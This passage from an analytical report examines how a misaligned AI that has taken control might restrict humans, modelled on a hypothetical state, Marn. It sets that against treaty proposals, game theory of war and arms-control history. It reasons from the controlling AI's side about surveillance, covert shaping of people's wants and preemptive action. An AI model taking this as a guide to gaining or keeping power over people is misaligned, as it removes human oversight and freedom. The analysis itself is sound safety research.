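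An AI that did not trust its estimate of the residual risk could instead reduce its possible loss, since it knows what it owns and where. It could move its most valuable equipment away from the Earth and guard the routes out of the solar system, which would protect it even if a rival were far more likely than it thought. Marn's assembly would lose only its access to space. But the AI would then rely on its guards to stop a rival superintelligence, and the chance that one slipped past them would be another tiny probability it could not reliably measure.

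## Working out which freedoms could remain

An AI in control that policed people to prevent a rival AI, instead of killing or confining them, would have little reason to interfere with choices that would not help anyone build one. A ban on superintelligence might therefore leave much of ordinary life alone.

### A ban that people have drafted

People have already planned how to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and their plans show how much freedom such a ban costs. The most detailed comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote the text of a sample treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people went on using the AI systems they already had. The main limits are on computing:

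| Activity | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Keeping up to 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together | No monitoring |
| Keeping more than that together | Only in a monitored building |

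The top limit is about a five-hundredth of the compute estimated for Grok 4. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 chips to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory and says the limits are meant to exempt most household and personal use. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, notes that 16 is twice the number the book calls clearly safe.

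Fixed limits on compute become less effective as training methods improve, so the draft would also ban some research. It would prohibit work on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training methods that use many scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Teaching, publishing or funding this work would also be illegal. Medical research, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks would stay legal, and Scher and colleagues want governments to encourage them. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

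Few people would come under this kind of scrutiny. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. If Marn's share of each group matched its share of the world's population, officials would need to follow about six people from the top companies and 90 conference-goers. If ten million people worldwide had the basic knowledge, 12,500 of them would live in Marn. The research ban would affect the other 99.9% of its people mainly by preventing inventions they might have used.

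Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would also give up some useful AI, hurt industry and create powers that governments could abuse. On abuse, they argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a greater danger to liberty. That argument does not help Marn, where power is already concentrated and a ban would protect whoever holds it.

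Scher and colleagues also mention the rival argument, suggesting that AIs might drive humanity extinct to prevent people from making powerful competitors. This is compatible with their belief that human inspectors could prevent a superintelligence while leaving most of life alone, because an indifferent AI has no reason to prefer the gentler method. For a lenient AI, though, their draft agreement is evidence against premise 4, that no method of prevention which leaves people their autonomy is good enough. The evidence is limited, since nobody has tried the agreement. Scher and colleagues think it would work if states adopted it now, but that new ways of developing AI could defeat it. They also hope it would last for decades, whereas the AI in control might need its ban to last for thousands of years.

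### From private life to the stars

Private life and culture do almost nothing to help a rival AI, so the AI in power would not need to forbid friendships, religious services or football matches. If it controlled the chips, it could also leave conversations unmonitored, because people plotting to build a rival could not do it without chips. Technical writing is the exception, because a rule against publishing or teaching forbidden methods would cover a textbook, and perhaps even a novel that explained such a method accurately enough.

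Local government is slightly more dangerous because states can hide things. Scher and colleagues worry that a government might pretend to hand over its chips while keeping some. Marn's assembly could vote for a secret budget, or order its police to keep inspectors away from a dam. The AI would have to know about large construction projects and heavy electricity use, and stop the assembly from exempting anyone from the ban. It would not need a say in taxes, schools, courts or the hospital. It could even leave much of the enforcement to Marn, since the draft agreement expects each country to set up its own agency to advise researchers and punish violations.

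Medicine and ordinary engineering are mostly safe, but there is no clean line between them and AI research. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". Scher and colleagues say that they might later have to restrict connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A neurologist in Marn looking for a dementia treatment might need such a map. The AI would have to follow the neurologist's work and step in only if someone began using the map to design a learning machine. The hospital might also want to train its own model to read scans, and the draft allows special permission for medical training runs.

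Nielsen worries about a wider class of dangers he calls recipes for ruin, which are cheap, simple instructions that a small group could follow to do catastrophic damage. A plague would not hurt the AI in control, but a lenient AI would care about the people the plague killed. Nielsen points out that a recipe's danger depends on its surroundings, such as whether people are immune to a disease. An AI that could make everyone in Marn immune might leave biologists free to do work that a human government would have to ban.

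General computing is harder to handle because the same machines can serve harmless and dangerous purposes. MIRI says that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so 16 H100s match roughly 50 to 160 home computers. If all ten million people in Marn owned a home computer, the machines would together match at least a million H100s, or 50 times the capacity of the data centre. This capacity would be hard to use for a single training run because home internet connections are too slow to link the machines. Scher and colleagues rely on this limit, which is one reason they would ban research into training on scattered computers.

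Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous if training kept getting cheaper. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of them, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Stopping research that makes training cheaper would keep home computers safe to own, while an AI that allowed it would eventually have to inspect everybody's computer. Banning the research would probably take away less freedom, since nearly everyone uses computers and very few people do this research. The AI would also have to limit what it told people, because they could train a model on its answers.

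An AI that feared a rival could not leave chip-making and general AI research alone, because that is how a rival would be built. It would have to track every AI chip from the factory to the data centre. It could be less strict about other chips. The draft agreement counts a chip as advanced only if it is made with a process of 28 nanometres or finer, and many chips in cars are made with older, coarser processes. Marn's factory might therefore carry on with little supervision until Marn wanted to modernise it or somebody ordered ten million of its chips.

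Settlement beyond the AI's sight is the most dangerous freedom, because the AI could not respond to a forbidden project in time. Suppose people from Marn reached the nearest star, just over four light-years away, with as many chips as Marn's data centre holds. On the earlier figures, they could train a rival in about two and a half years. News of it would take more than four years to reach the AI on Earth, and any response would take at least four more. The AI could forbid the journey, or it could let people settle wherever they liked as long as some of its own machines went with them. Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, suggests in a comment that humanity may not need a separate territory, and that people could live throughout the AI's civilisation, within their own share of its computing. They would presumably have to be digital minds.

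Most people spend nearly all their time on the safer activities, so the AI could remove most of the danger without changing most of what they do each day. The loss would emerge more slowly, as Marn missed out on discoveries.

### Freezing, watching and shaping

An AI in control could freeze technology by destroying AI chips and the factories that make them. This would lengthen the breakout time, which is how long a group that broke the rules would need to finish a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that a country without existing chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more to build what it lacked, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They still prefer to keep the chips and monitor them, because the chips are useful. Von Neumann's point that useful technologies can't be separated from harmful ones also applies to a freeze, since the further back the AI set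 technology, the more medicine and engineering people would lose. But a freeze would protect privacy, because nobody would need to watch people who lacked the means to build a superintelligence.

Another way is to watch everyone and leave most choices open. The best-known scheme of this kind is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers the possibility that civilisation will reach a level of technology that almost certainly devastates it by default. Bostrom argues that preventing this in general would require far stronger global government and preventive policing, which stops people before they act. His example of such policing is a "freedom tag" that everyone would have to wear. According to *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a post on a mailing list, the tag would transmit encrypted audio and video and pick out signs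 of undesirable behaviour. At $140 each, tags for the whole world would cost less than 1% of its yearly output, and Marn's share would be $1.4 billion.

Bostrom argues for surveillance and global government but also discusses their downsides, as a commenter pointed out on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising him. Its writer agreed and said that his argument is only "pro tanto", meaning that it gives a reason which other reasons might outweigh.

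With tags, Marn's people could still choose almost anything, but they would always be watched. Some would avoid a protest or an embarrassing visit to the doctor, even if the watcher had no interest in either. The tags would also collect far more than the AI needed, since cameras pointed at the chips would catch a rival project without recording people's daily lives.

The AI could also quietly shape what people want. Schools, films and well-timed advice could make AI research seem dull or shameful until nobody tried it. The research would stay legal and nobody would wear a tag. This would probably be the most comfortable of the three options, but it would do the most damage to autonomy, because people would carry out the AI's decisions while believing they were their own.

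Open influence is different because people can refuse a salary or dispute an argument as long as they know who is behind it. In 1994, several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work, and Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for AI researchers who would lose their jobs. The AI in control could make Marn's researchers a similar offer, and could publish its evidence that a rival would probably turn on the people who built it.

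**Example – a student in Marn**

A gifted student in Marn might one day try to build a rival. The three methods stop this at different points.

| Method | What happens to the student | What everyone else gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing technology | Wants to build a rival but cannot find any chips | Whatever advanced computing would have given them |
| Watching everyone | Starts work and loses the chips the same day | Privacy |
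| Shaping what people want | Loses interest at the age of twelve without knowing why | Confidence that their wishes are their own |

Gentle shaping would also be unreliable. In an earlier example, 50 of Marn's 5,000 skilled people would join a project to build a rival. If shaping reduced this number a thousandfold, to an average of 0.05 at any time, there would still be a 5% chance that at least one such person existed. That is far above a residual risk of one in a billion. To get close to that by shaping alone, the AI would have to influence people so thoroughly that little of their own judgement survived. Controlling the chips would protect the AI better and harm people less, so an AI that cared about their wishes would have good reason to choose that instead.

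### What a stronger enforcer could leave alone

Human inspectors have to intrude partly because they are slow. At a third of its top speed, Marn's data centre could reach the draft agreement's top limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 21 hours. In a dispute, a country would have five days to answer an inquiry, according to MIRI's summary. A forbidden run that began when the inquiry arrived would finish about four days before the answer was due. The draft therefore puts continuous monitoring inside the building and lets inspectors insist on cables too slow for training. An AI that could notice a forbidden run within minutes and switch off the chips could leave Marn's technicians alone and let them use cables as fast as they liked.

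Inspectors also find it hard to tell what a chip is doing. Scher and colleagues want chips with built-in controls, because finer control would allow more uses with fewer inspections. They think secure versions may take two to five more years of work. The AI in control could give Marn finished ones. Such a chip might report only whether it was training a large general-purpose model and keep everything else private. Human inspectors might see much more, so the draft has to make special arrangements for military and intelligence data centres.

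Scher and colleagues set their limits low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. A superintelligence would have a much better idea and might allow training runs that a careful human regulator would forbid. It might also find that less compute is dangerous than people thought, and set a stricter limit.

The draft's last resort is a military strike on a data centre. An AI that could turn off the chips would seldom need force.

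These abilities would also let the AI intrude much further than any inspector could without people noticing. Marn's people could count human inspectors and see which rooms they entered, but they couldn't tell whether the chips reported more than the AI had promised.

### Whether this would be autonomy

Suppose the AI controls only AI research, chips and unaccompanied journeys into space. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov explains why people could still live well. A superintelligence could adopt non-coercion as one of its aims and let things that already exist develop in their own way, even if it could have designed something better. It might even leave people some problems to solve, so that their lives still had meaningful challenges. But people would have only a small share of the universe's matter, too little for any individual's mind to grow to match the strongest AIs.

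Nesov's other post, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, proposes a test for whether a decision is a person's own. A person's legitimate choices are those they would make across all the ways their life could go, excluding any in which something rewrites their brain or a much cleverer being manipulates them. A superintelligence could not make these decisions for people, because with too much of its help the decisions would no longer be theirs. Human judgement would therefore still be necessary even if AI did everything else better.

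Nesov does not apply his test to a ban on rivals, but the result is fairly clear. Quiet shaping fails because, if the student would have loved AI research in most unmanipulated lives, losing interest at twelve was not the student's own choice. A research ban passes because it removes an option without changing how people make up their minds. The speed of light also removes options, and we don't think of it as taking away our agency.

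One worry about the test is that, as Nesov accepts, these lives might exist only in the superintelligence's imagination. By this reasoning, the AI could dissolve Marn's assembly and carry out the votes it predicted the members would have cast. The test also gives the AI no reason to respect anyone's decisions. Nesov says a superintelligence may ignore humans, just as the physical world may send an asteroid.

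The philosopher Robert Sparrow would call Marn unfree however well the AI behaved. His *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) opens with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that, if we were lucky, computers in control might keep us as pets. Sparrow uses Philip Pettit's version of the republican view that Bales mentions, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they see them. Democratic laws can avoid being arbitrary because citizens can challenge them. A pet allowed anywhere in the house cannot challenge its owner, so it is not free even if the owner is kind.

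Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without having to bow and scrape. Sparrow thinks we would fail this test with a superintelligence, because we would try to please it, as dogs try to please us, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction.

An AI that consulted people and took their advice would not satisfy Sparrow. He argues that people under another's power are free only if they can stop its use when the reasons given for it don't convince them, and that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it. Like most writers on superintelligence, he assumes that nobody could overthrow a superintelligent AI. Even if the AI would never want to harm us, it would be able to, and for Sparrow that is enough to make us unfree.

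To be free in Sparrow's sense, Marn's people would need the power to remove the AI in control, and a rival AI may be their only way of getting it. An AI that cannot tolerate a rival therefore cannot tolerate people who are free in this sense, even if it never interferes with anything else. Premise 4 is true almost by definition if autonomy means freedom in Sparrow's sense, but much less obviously true if it means being able to run a hospital, a school system and a court without asking permission.

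Under MIRI's draft agreement, countries would join by choice, review the agreement every three years and be able to leave with a year's notice. If Marn had accepted its chip limits in this way, they would be a form of self-government. Sparrow would call the same limits domination if the AI imposed them, although the technicians in the data centre might have the same working day.

The published reply to Sparrow, Luck's *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this must be bad. Luck replaces the AI in Sparrow's argument with God. God could interfere in our choices, and we could not overthrow God or meet God as equals. If Sparrow were right, we should hope that God does not exist. This gives readers who would like there to be a God a reason to doubt Sparrow's argument, but others can accept the conclusion and keep the argument.

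Luck's stronger point is that we should not want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a rich and decadent humanity that decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would have to allow this. Luck thinks an AI able to step in would be better, even though it would dominate us. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children, but only as much as adequate care requires. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as possible while somebody can still stop us for the right reasons. He does not claim that adults need parents, and he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

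Luck's reply can justify the AI in control only when the AI has good reasons. It might justify stopping Marn from building something that would probably kill its makers, but not stopping Marn only to protect the AI's claim to distant galaxies. The AI in control is misaligned and merely lenient, so it would often act in its own interest. But the same ban could serve both purposes, and nobody in Marn could tell from the ban alone which reason the AI had.

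Sparrow's argument implies that every arrangement a takeover might leave open is wrong, so it does not help much in choosing between them. But Luck points out that, for Pettit, non-domination comes in degrees. An arrangement in which the AI can interfere with fewer choices, and has to follow public rules when it interferes, may be better than one in which it decides everything, even if neither makes people free.

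### A sample charter

**Example – a charter for Marn**

The AI in control might offer Marn the following terms. They borrow several numbers and procedures from MIRI's draft.

1. People decide for themselves about family, religion, language, art and private conversation. The AI puts no cameras or microphones in homes.
2. The assembly makes and enforces all laws that do not conflict with this charter. The AI may read the electricity meter of any building that draws more than 20 kilowatts, roughly what 16 AI chips use.
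3. Medicine, farming, construction and other engineering are free. The AI may stop a project only if it would help somebody build a general-purpose AI, and must say which part of the project is the problem.
4. Anyone may own up to 16 AI chips. Larger collections stay in the data centre, which belongs to Marn. All AI chips can run existing models, and all of them shut down any training run that reaches 10²³ FLOP.
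5. Nobody may develop better AI chips or better ways to train general-purpose AI. Researchers who lose their work keep their salaries and may study anything else.
6. Anyone may leave the Earth on a ship that carries the AI's observers.
7. The AI does not secretly try to change what people want. It may argue with them openly and in its own name.
8. When the AI stops a project under Article 3, it gives its reasons within five days. A court appointed by the assembly may then overrule it.
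9. The AI and the assembly review the charter every three years.

These terms would let Marn build its hospital but not restart AI research in the data centre. They don't cover Mercury, so they return no power over anything beyond Marn.

Article 8 is the charter's main concession to Sparrow, and it would be difficult to apply. Suppose the AI stopped the neurologist's work on dementia and the neurologist went to court. To show that a finding was dangerous, the AI might have to explain how somebody could use it to build a rival. Human governments have the same difficulty with nuclear secrets. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. Under MIRI's draft, the detailed results of tests on new AI models would also be secret by default. Marn's judges might have to accept a vague summary, or trust an expert who had seen the evidence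 and could not discuss it. The court could also mistakenly release a finding that led to a rival, so the AI would accept its authority only if the occasional mistake was unlikely to be disastrous.

The AI would also have to keep its promises with nobody able to enforce them. Marn could detect some violations, such as a chip that shut down at a lower limit than the charter allowed. Article 7 would be the hardest to check, because people whose wishes the AI had secretly changed would probably feel as sure of those wishes as anybody else, and might happily vote for the charter at every review. Nesov's test could in principle expose the change, but it requires working out how those people's lives would have gone without the AI, and only the AI could do that.

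## Testing whether the limits could later be lifted

The sample charter gives Marn a review every three years, which is useful only if the AI in control might one day agree to drop some of its limits. But Marn's people face a dilemma. If they are too weak to build a rival AI, they cannot make the AI in control do anything, and they keep their say over the world only as long as it allows. If they are strong enough to build one, the AI in control has a reason to stop them before they finish.

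This reasoning assumes that people can hold an AI to an agreement only if they can hurt it. Political scientists have studied a similar problem between states, in which a strong country must decide whether to let a weaker one grow.

### Why a strong state attacks early

There is usually some agreement that two states would both prefer to a destructive war, and the same is true of the AI in control and a strong rival. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot convince others that it will keep its promise once it is stronger.

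In Fearon's model, a rising state A and a declining state B divide something worth 1 in every period. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on. B can fight now, while A is weak, or accept a deal and face a stronger A in the next period. Once A is stronger, it will demand as much as B would give up to avoid a war. The most A can do to buy peace today is to let B have everything for one period. B does better by attacking at once if

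δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where:

- p₁ is A's chance of winning a war now
- p₂ is its chance of winning later
- c is what a war would cost B
- δ, between 0 and 1, is how much each side values the next period compared with this one.

The more patient B is, the smaller the rise in A's chance of winning that would lead B to attack. Suppose A has no chance of winning today, δ is 0.99, and B would give up ten periods' worth of everything the two states divide by going to war. B then attacks if A's chance would rise to just over 0.1%. An AI planning for millions of years would be more patient than any state.

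Fearon stresses that B attacks even though it knows A's motives perfectly and knows that A would also like to avoid a war. So an AI that could read the mind of everyone in Marn, and found that they all meant to keep their word, would still have the same problem as B. In his account, B fears a later attack less than it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. An AI in control might likewise fear having to give some of its resources to a rival, even if the rival never attacked.

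Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are dividing. If both are very patient, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the other side's chance of winning. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, Δ has to exceed 11 percentage points. For a lenient AI acting against Marn, d would consist mostly of the value it places on Marn's people. If that is a billionth of its resources, it acts against any change that would raise Marn's chance of taking over by more than about a billionth. This is the same threshold as in the earlier model of cost and risk, reached from the theory of war.

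Powell's article also discusses a later model of Fearon's that offers some encouragement. In it, states bargain over territory that itself makes its owner stronger, and they never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. Conceding something that changes the odds suddenly, such as a mountain pass, can start a war. An AI could therefore loosen its limits in small steps wherever the danger rose smoothly. If the danger from AI development rises in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky believes, one extra permission could cause such a jump, and nobody might know which one until Marn had it.

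Powell describes another reason to attack, unrelated to changes in power. Guarding against an enemy forever may take more resources than removing it once. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment. Instead, the United States continued deterring the Soviet Union for nearly four more decades. This reason should matter less to an AI in control, because watching Marn takes a smaller share of the AI's resources as the AI grows.

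The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to AI and argues that states might attack one another before one of them develops superintelligence. The case of Marn differs because the AI is the party that fears losing its lead, and it is so strong that an attack would hardly be a war.

### Who would keep a human promise

Suppose the assembly of Marn, a state of ten million people, promises that its people will never build a superintelligence. The assembly cannot speak for the fifty specialists who would secretly join a project to build a rival, and it may not know who they are. This problem doesn't arise in Fearon's main model, because each state acts as one person and its promise is a promise by everyone in it.

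A generation that makes a promise cannot commit later generations to keeping it. Powell cites Congress's inability to bind its successors as an example of a commitment problem inside a country. If each 25-year generation had a 99% chance of renewing the promise, it would have about a 67% chance of lasting a thousand years and under a 2% chance of lasting ten thousand.

The AI would also learn very little about the present generation from the promise. In another of Fearon's models, a state can announce its intentions, truthfully or not, before the other side makes a demand. If the announcement requires no sacrifice, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears, because every state would choose the words that led to the mildest demand. An announcement is informative only if it comes with a sacrifice that a state with other plans would not want to make. Marn could dismantle its chip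 factory, which would be a real sacrifice for anybody hoping to build a rival. Fearon notes that a rising state may do well to give away some of its new strength for this reason. Dismantling the factory might keep Marn safe, but it would also leave Marn weak.

Only shaping what people want could make it nearly certain that later generations would keep the limits, and people who agreed to that would give up the freedom they hoped to gain by agreeing.

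The AI's own promises have the opposite weakness. Suppose it promises to lift the research ban in a hundred years. By then it will be far stronger than it is today. In Fearon's model, a rising state may restrain itself because its rival can attack while the rival still has the advantage. Marn never has the advantage, so it can't punish the AI for breaking its promise. The AI would keep its promise only if it cared enough about Marn or had changed itself so that it couldn't break it.

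### Breakout time and the Iran deal

States that distrust each other's promises sometimes agree on limits that would make a violation take longer. When six powers and Iran agreed to limit Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, the negotiators based the strictness of the limits on Iran's breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb if it broke the rules.

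According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the six powers' realistic aim was to make breakout difficult and unattractive, since Iran already had the knowledge and industry to make a bomb. Iran agreed to keep no more than 6,104 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to use only 5,060 of them for enrichment for ten years. It also agreed to hold at most 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to low levels. Together these limits meant that Iran would need at least a year to make enough bomb-grade uranium for one weapon. Before the negotiations, it would have needed two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). A year would give world powers time to respond, according to the Council on Foreign Relations guide *What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?*

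The measure leaves out the several months or more that Iran would still need, once it had the material, to turn it into a working weapon. The Arms Control Association also reports that American intelligence agencies thought Iran more likely to use secret sites than declared ones, a route that analysts call "sneak-out". Counting the centrifuges in declared buildings would not detect this, so the deal gave inspectors a right to visit other places.

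A rival AI is a harder case than a nuclear bomb. The months between having uranium and having a bomb give inspectors extra time, but a finished AI is a file that its makers could copy to other machines in hours. The Arms Control Association argues that Iran would be unlikely to break the rules for a single untested bomb, and that making several would take longer and be easier to detect, but a rival might need only one superintelligence.

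The Iran deal also had limits that expired on set dates, whether or not anyone had become better at detecting a breach or responding to one. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, even if Iran obeyed every rule, its breakout time would fall to about ten weeks from year 13 and to under three weeks from year 16. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Program* projected a breakout time of days or weeks after year 15 if Iran expanded its program as planned.

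The deal broke down before the schedule was complete. The United States left in 2018, Iran exceeded its limits, and by December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily until the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then shut the inspectors out of its key sites, and another war began in February 2026. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the agency reported in November 2026 that it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026) explains that the uranium was enriched to 60%, compared with a limit of 3.67% under the deal and the 90% needed for a bomb.

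The bombing may have lengthened Iran's breakout time, but the rest of the world also lost sight of the programme. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026) reports Iran's position that talks on monitoring cannot go ahead while it faces military threats. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for strikes. Marn might likewise come to see the AI's observers as cover for an attack. If the AI needed Marn's consent to monitor Marn's laboratories, it could lose access to them whenever it threatened force.

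### A rule for releasing a freedom

The use of breakout time suggests a rule that the negotiators did not state in these words. Let B be the breakout time, D the time it takes the AI to notice a breach, and R the time it takes to stop the project. The AI can safely release a freedom when

D + R < B

B should be the time people would need on the fastest route they could take in secret, counted until the rival can defend itself or escape.

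The time the AI takes to notice varies between attempts, so it also needs to know how often it would be too late. If it has the same chance of noticing on every day of the project, and notices after D days on average, the chance of being too late is e^(−(B−R)/D).

**Example – giving Marn back its data centre**

Marn asks to use its 20,000 chips without approval for each job. Training a rival on them would take about 900 days. Inspectors working at human speed would notice the training after 30 days on average and need ten more to stop it. Suppose Marn's researchers may also look for training methods that need less compute, and that they cut the compute needed sixfold each year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for the AI industry.

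| Years of free research | Breakout time | Chance that the inspectors are too late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 days | 1 in 8 trillion |
| 1 | 150 days | About 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 25 days | 61% |

Releasing the data centre is extremely safe on the first day but extremely dangerous two years later, even though nobody has added a chip. An AI that noticed a breach within an hour on average, and could switch off the chips at once, would do far better. But to miss no more than one attempt in 630 million, the limit from the earlier calculation of total risk over a thousand years, it would need a breakout time about 20 times as long as its average detection time. If Marn's breakout time shrank sixfold each year, it would fall to 20 hours in just under four years.

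If the ban on research into cheaper training stayed, the breakout time would shorten much more slowly, and the AI could let Marn use the chips freely for a long time. So the rule favours lifting the limits on hardware before those on research. It also favours lifting limits when set conditions are met rather than on fixed dates, because a limit that expires in year 15 may expire at a dangerous time.

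The formula overstates the inspectors' chance of noticing a breach because it assumes that chance is the same every day. Anybody planning a breach would study how the inspectors worked and hide it where they were least likely to look. The rule also depends on the AI having a right to inspect. If the assembly could turn its observers away, D would have no upper limit and the rule would fail. The rule can therefore allow the assembly many freedoms, but not the freedom to refuse inspection, which an assembly with real power over its own territory would normally expect to have.

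### West Germany and Japan

Some historical cases test the dilemma, because victorious states have sometimes disarmed a defeated people, controlled its science and later had to decide whether to lift these limits.

The four victorious powers governed occupied Germany through the Allied Control Council. Its *Control of Scientific Research* (1946) prohibited applied military research and aimed to steer other research "along peaceful lines". Banned subjects included applied nuclear physics and aerodynamics. Researchers had to register with the commander of their zone, and a court could impose the death penalty for serious violations. The Council removed scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis, but it did not dismiss scientists merely for past work on weapons.

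Three years later, the Western occupiers let West Germans run most of their own affairs. Under the terms in the Federal Register (1949), the occupiers kept control of disarmament and related research, along with restrictions on industry, civil aviation and foreign affairs. They could also demand and verify information. These terms were close to those of Marn's charter, which also provided for inspectors.

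In October 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised in the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954) that West Germany would not make atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The occupation ended in May 1955, and West Germany became a sovereign member of NATO. *Protocol No. III on the Control of Armaments* (1954), part of the same settlement, took effect that month and remained in force until 2011. The Allies therefore lifted most of their limits within ten years, but formal arms controls lasted another 56 years.

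When asked in the British Parliament how the Allies had obtained Adenauer's promise, the foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, said they had asked for nothing. Hansard's *Weapons Manufacture* records him calling it "a voluntary act by the German Chancellor" that had greatly helped the talks. Adenauer wanted sovereignty and knew what would reassure the French, so the promise was voluntary but also a bargaining move. It was still better than one dictated by the Allies, because Germans had some reason to think of it as their own.

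The occupiers moved quickly because they needed allies. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, the American government wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union. The French parliament rejected a plan for a joint European army in August 1954, and the Allies agreed within weeks that West Germany would join NATO instead. American, British and French troops stayed in West Germany, which protected it and made a German nuclear bomb less necessary and harder to hide.

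The limits on Japan were cruder. In November 1945, American troops destroyed Japan's cyclotrons, machines that accelerate particles for research, and dumped some of them in Tokyo Bay. The cyclotrons were of little use for making a bomb. American scientists protested, and the War Department admitted that destroying them had been a mistake. The occupiers also banned Japanese aviation, including research and teaching. A 1946 policy paper, published by the U.S. State Department, proposed letting Japan mine and process radioactive materials only with the occupation command's specific approval, and under enough surveillance to prevent stockpiling for war.

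Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952, during the Korean War, when the United States needed it as a base and a supplier. Its physicists built a new cyclotron the same year, and its firms returned to making aircraft. But Japan had been banned from making aircraft for seven years, while other countries moved from propellers to jets, and it never recovered its wartime place in the industry. People who regained the right to do AI research after a long ban would be in a similar position, but much further behind.

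Japan has more than forty tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Europe, and could probably build nuclear weapons fairly quickly. The United States tolerates this. International inspectors monitor the material, Japan depends on American protection, and a Japanese bomb would not give Japan control of the world.

Both countries are counterexamples to the dilemma as it applies to states. They became capable of making the forbidden weapons and regained real influence, and their former occupiers did not attack them. The reasons for this do not carry over easily to an AI in control. The Allies had a stronger enemy to worry about than Germany or Japan, and they needed what Germans and Japanese could do. An AI with its own factories and no competitors would have neither reason for restraint. It would also lose far more if it misjudged the danger, since a rival superintelligence might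 take everything, while a West German bomb would have been one among several. The occupiers could also rely on elections, trade and shared fears to bring the two societies closer to their own, and there is no obvious equivalent between people and a misaligned AI.

### Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Inspectors destroyed large stocks. Iraq secretly destroyed others and kept few records, so it could not later prove that they were gone. The inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. They found no active weapons programme and asked for more time, but an American-led coalition invaded in March 2003. The coalition's search teams then concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles for years.

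Iraq's denials were true, but they were easy to make, and a government with hidden weapons would have made the same ones. Saddam Hussein also had a reason not to sound too convincing, since he wanted Iran to think that he might still have the weapons. This fits Fearon's other explanation for war, which is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Other states may therefore have no more reason to believe an honest statement than a bluff.

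Iraq might have been invaded even if everyone had believed it had disarmed. The search teams found that Saddam hoped to resume some of his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, which is another example of the commitment problem. American and British aircraft had patrolled Iraqi airspace for twelve years, and supporters of the war argued that this could not go on indefinitely, much as Eisenhower had worried about the cost of deterrence. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government was less willing to accept small risks. It could also get anything it needed from Iraq by replacing the government.

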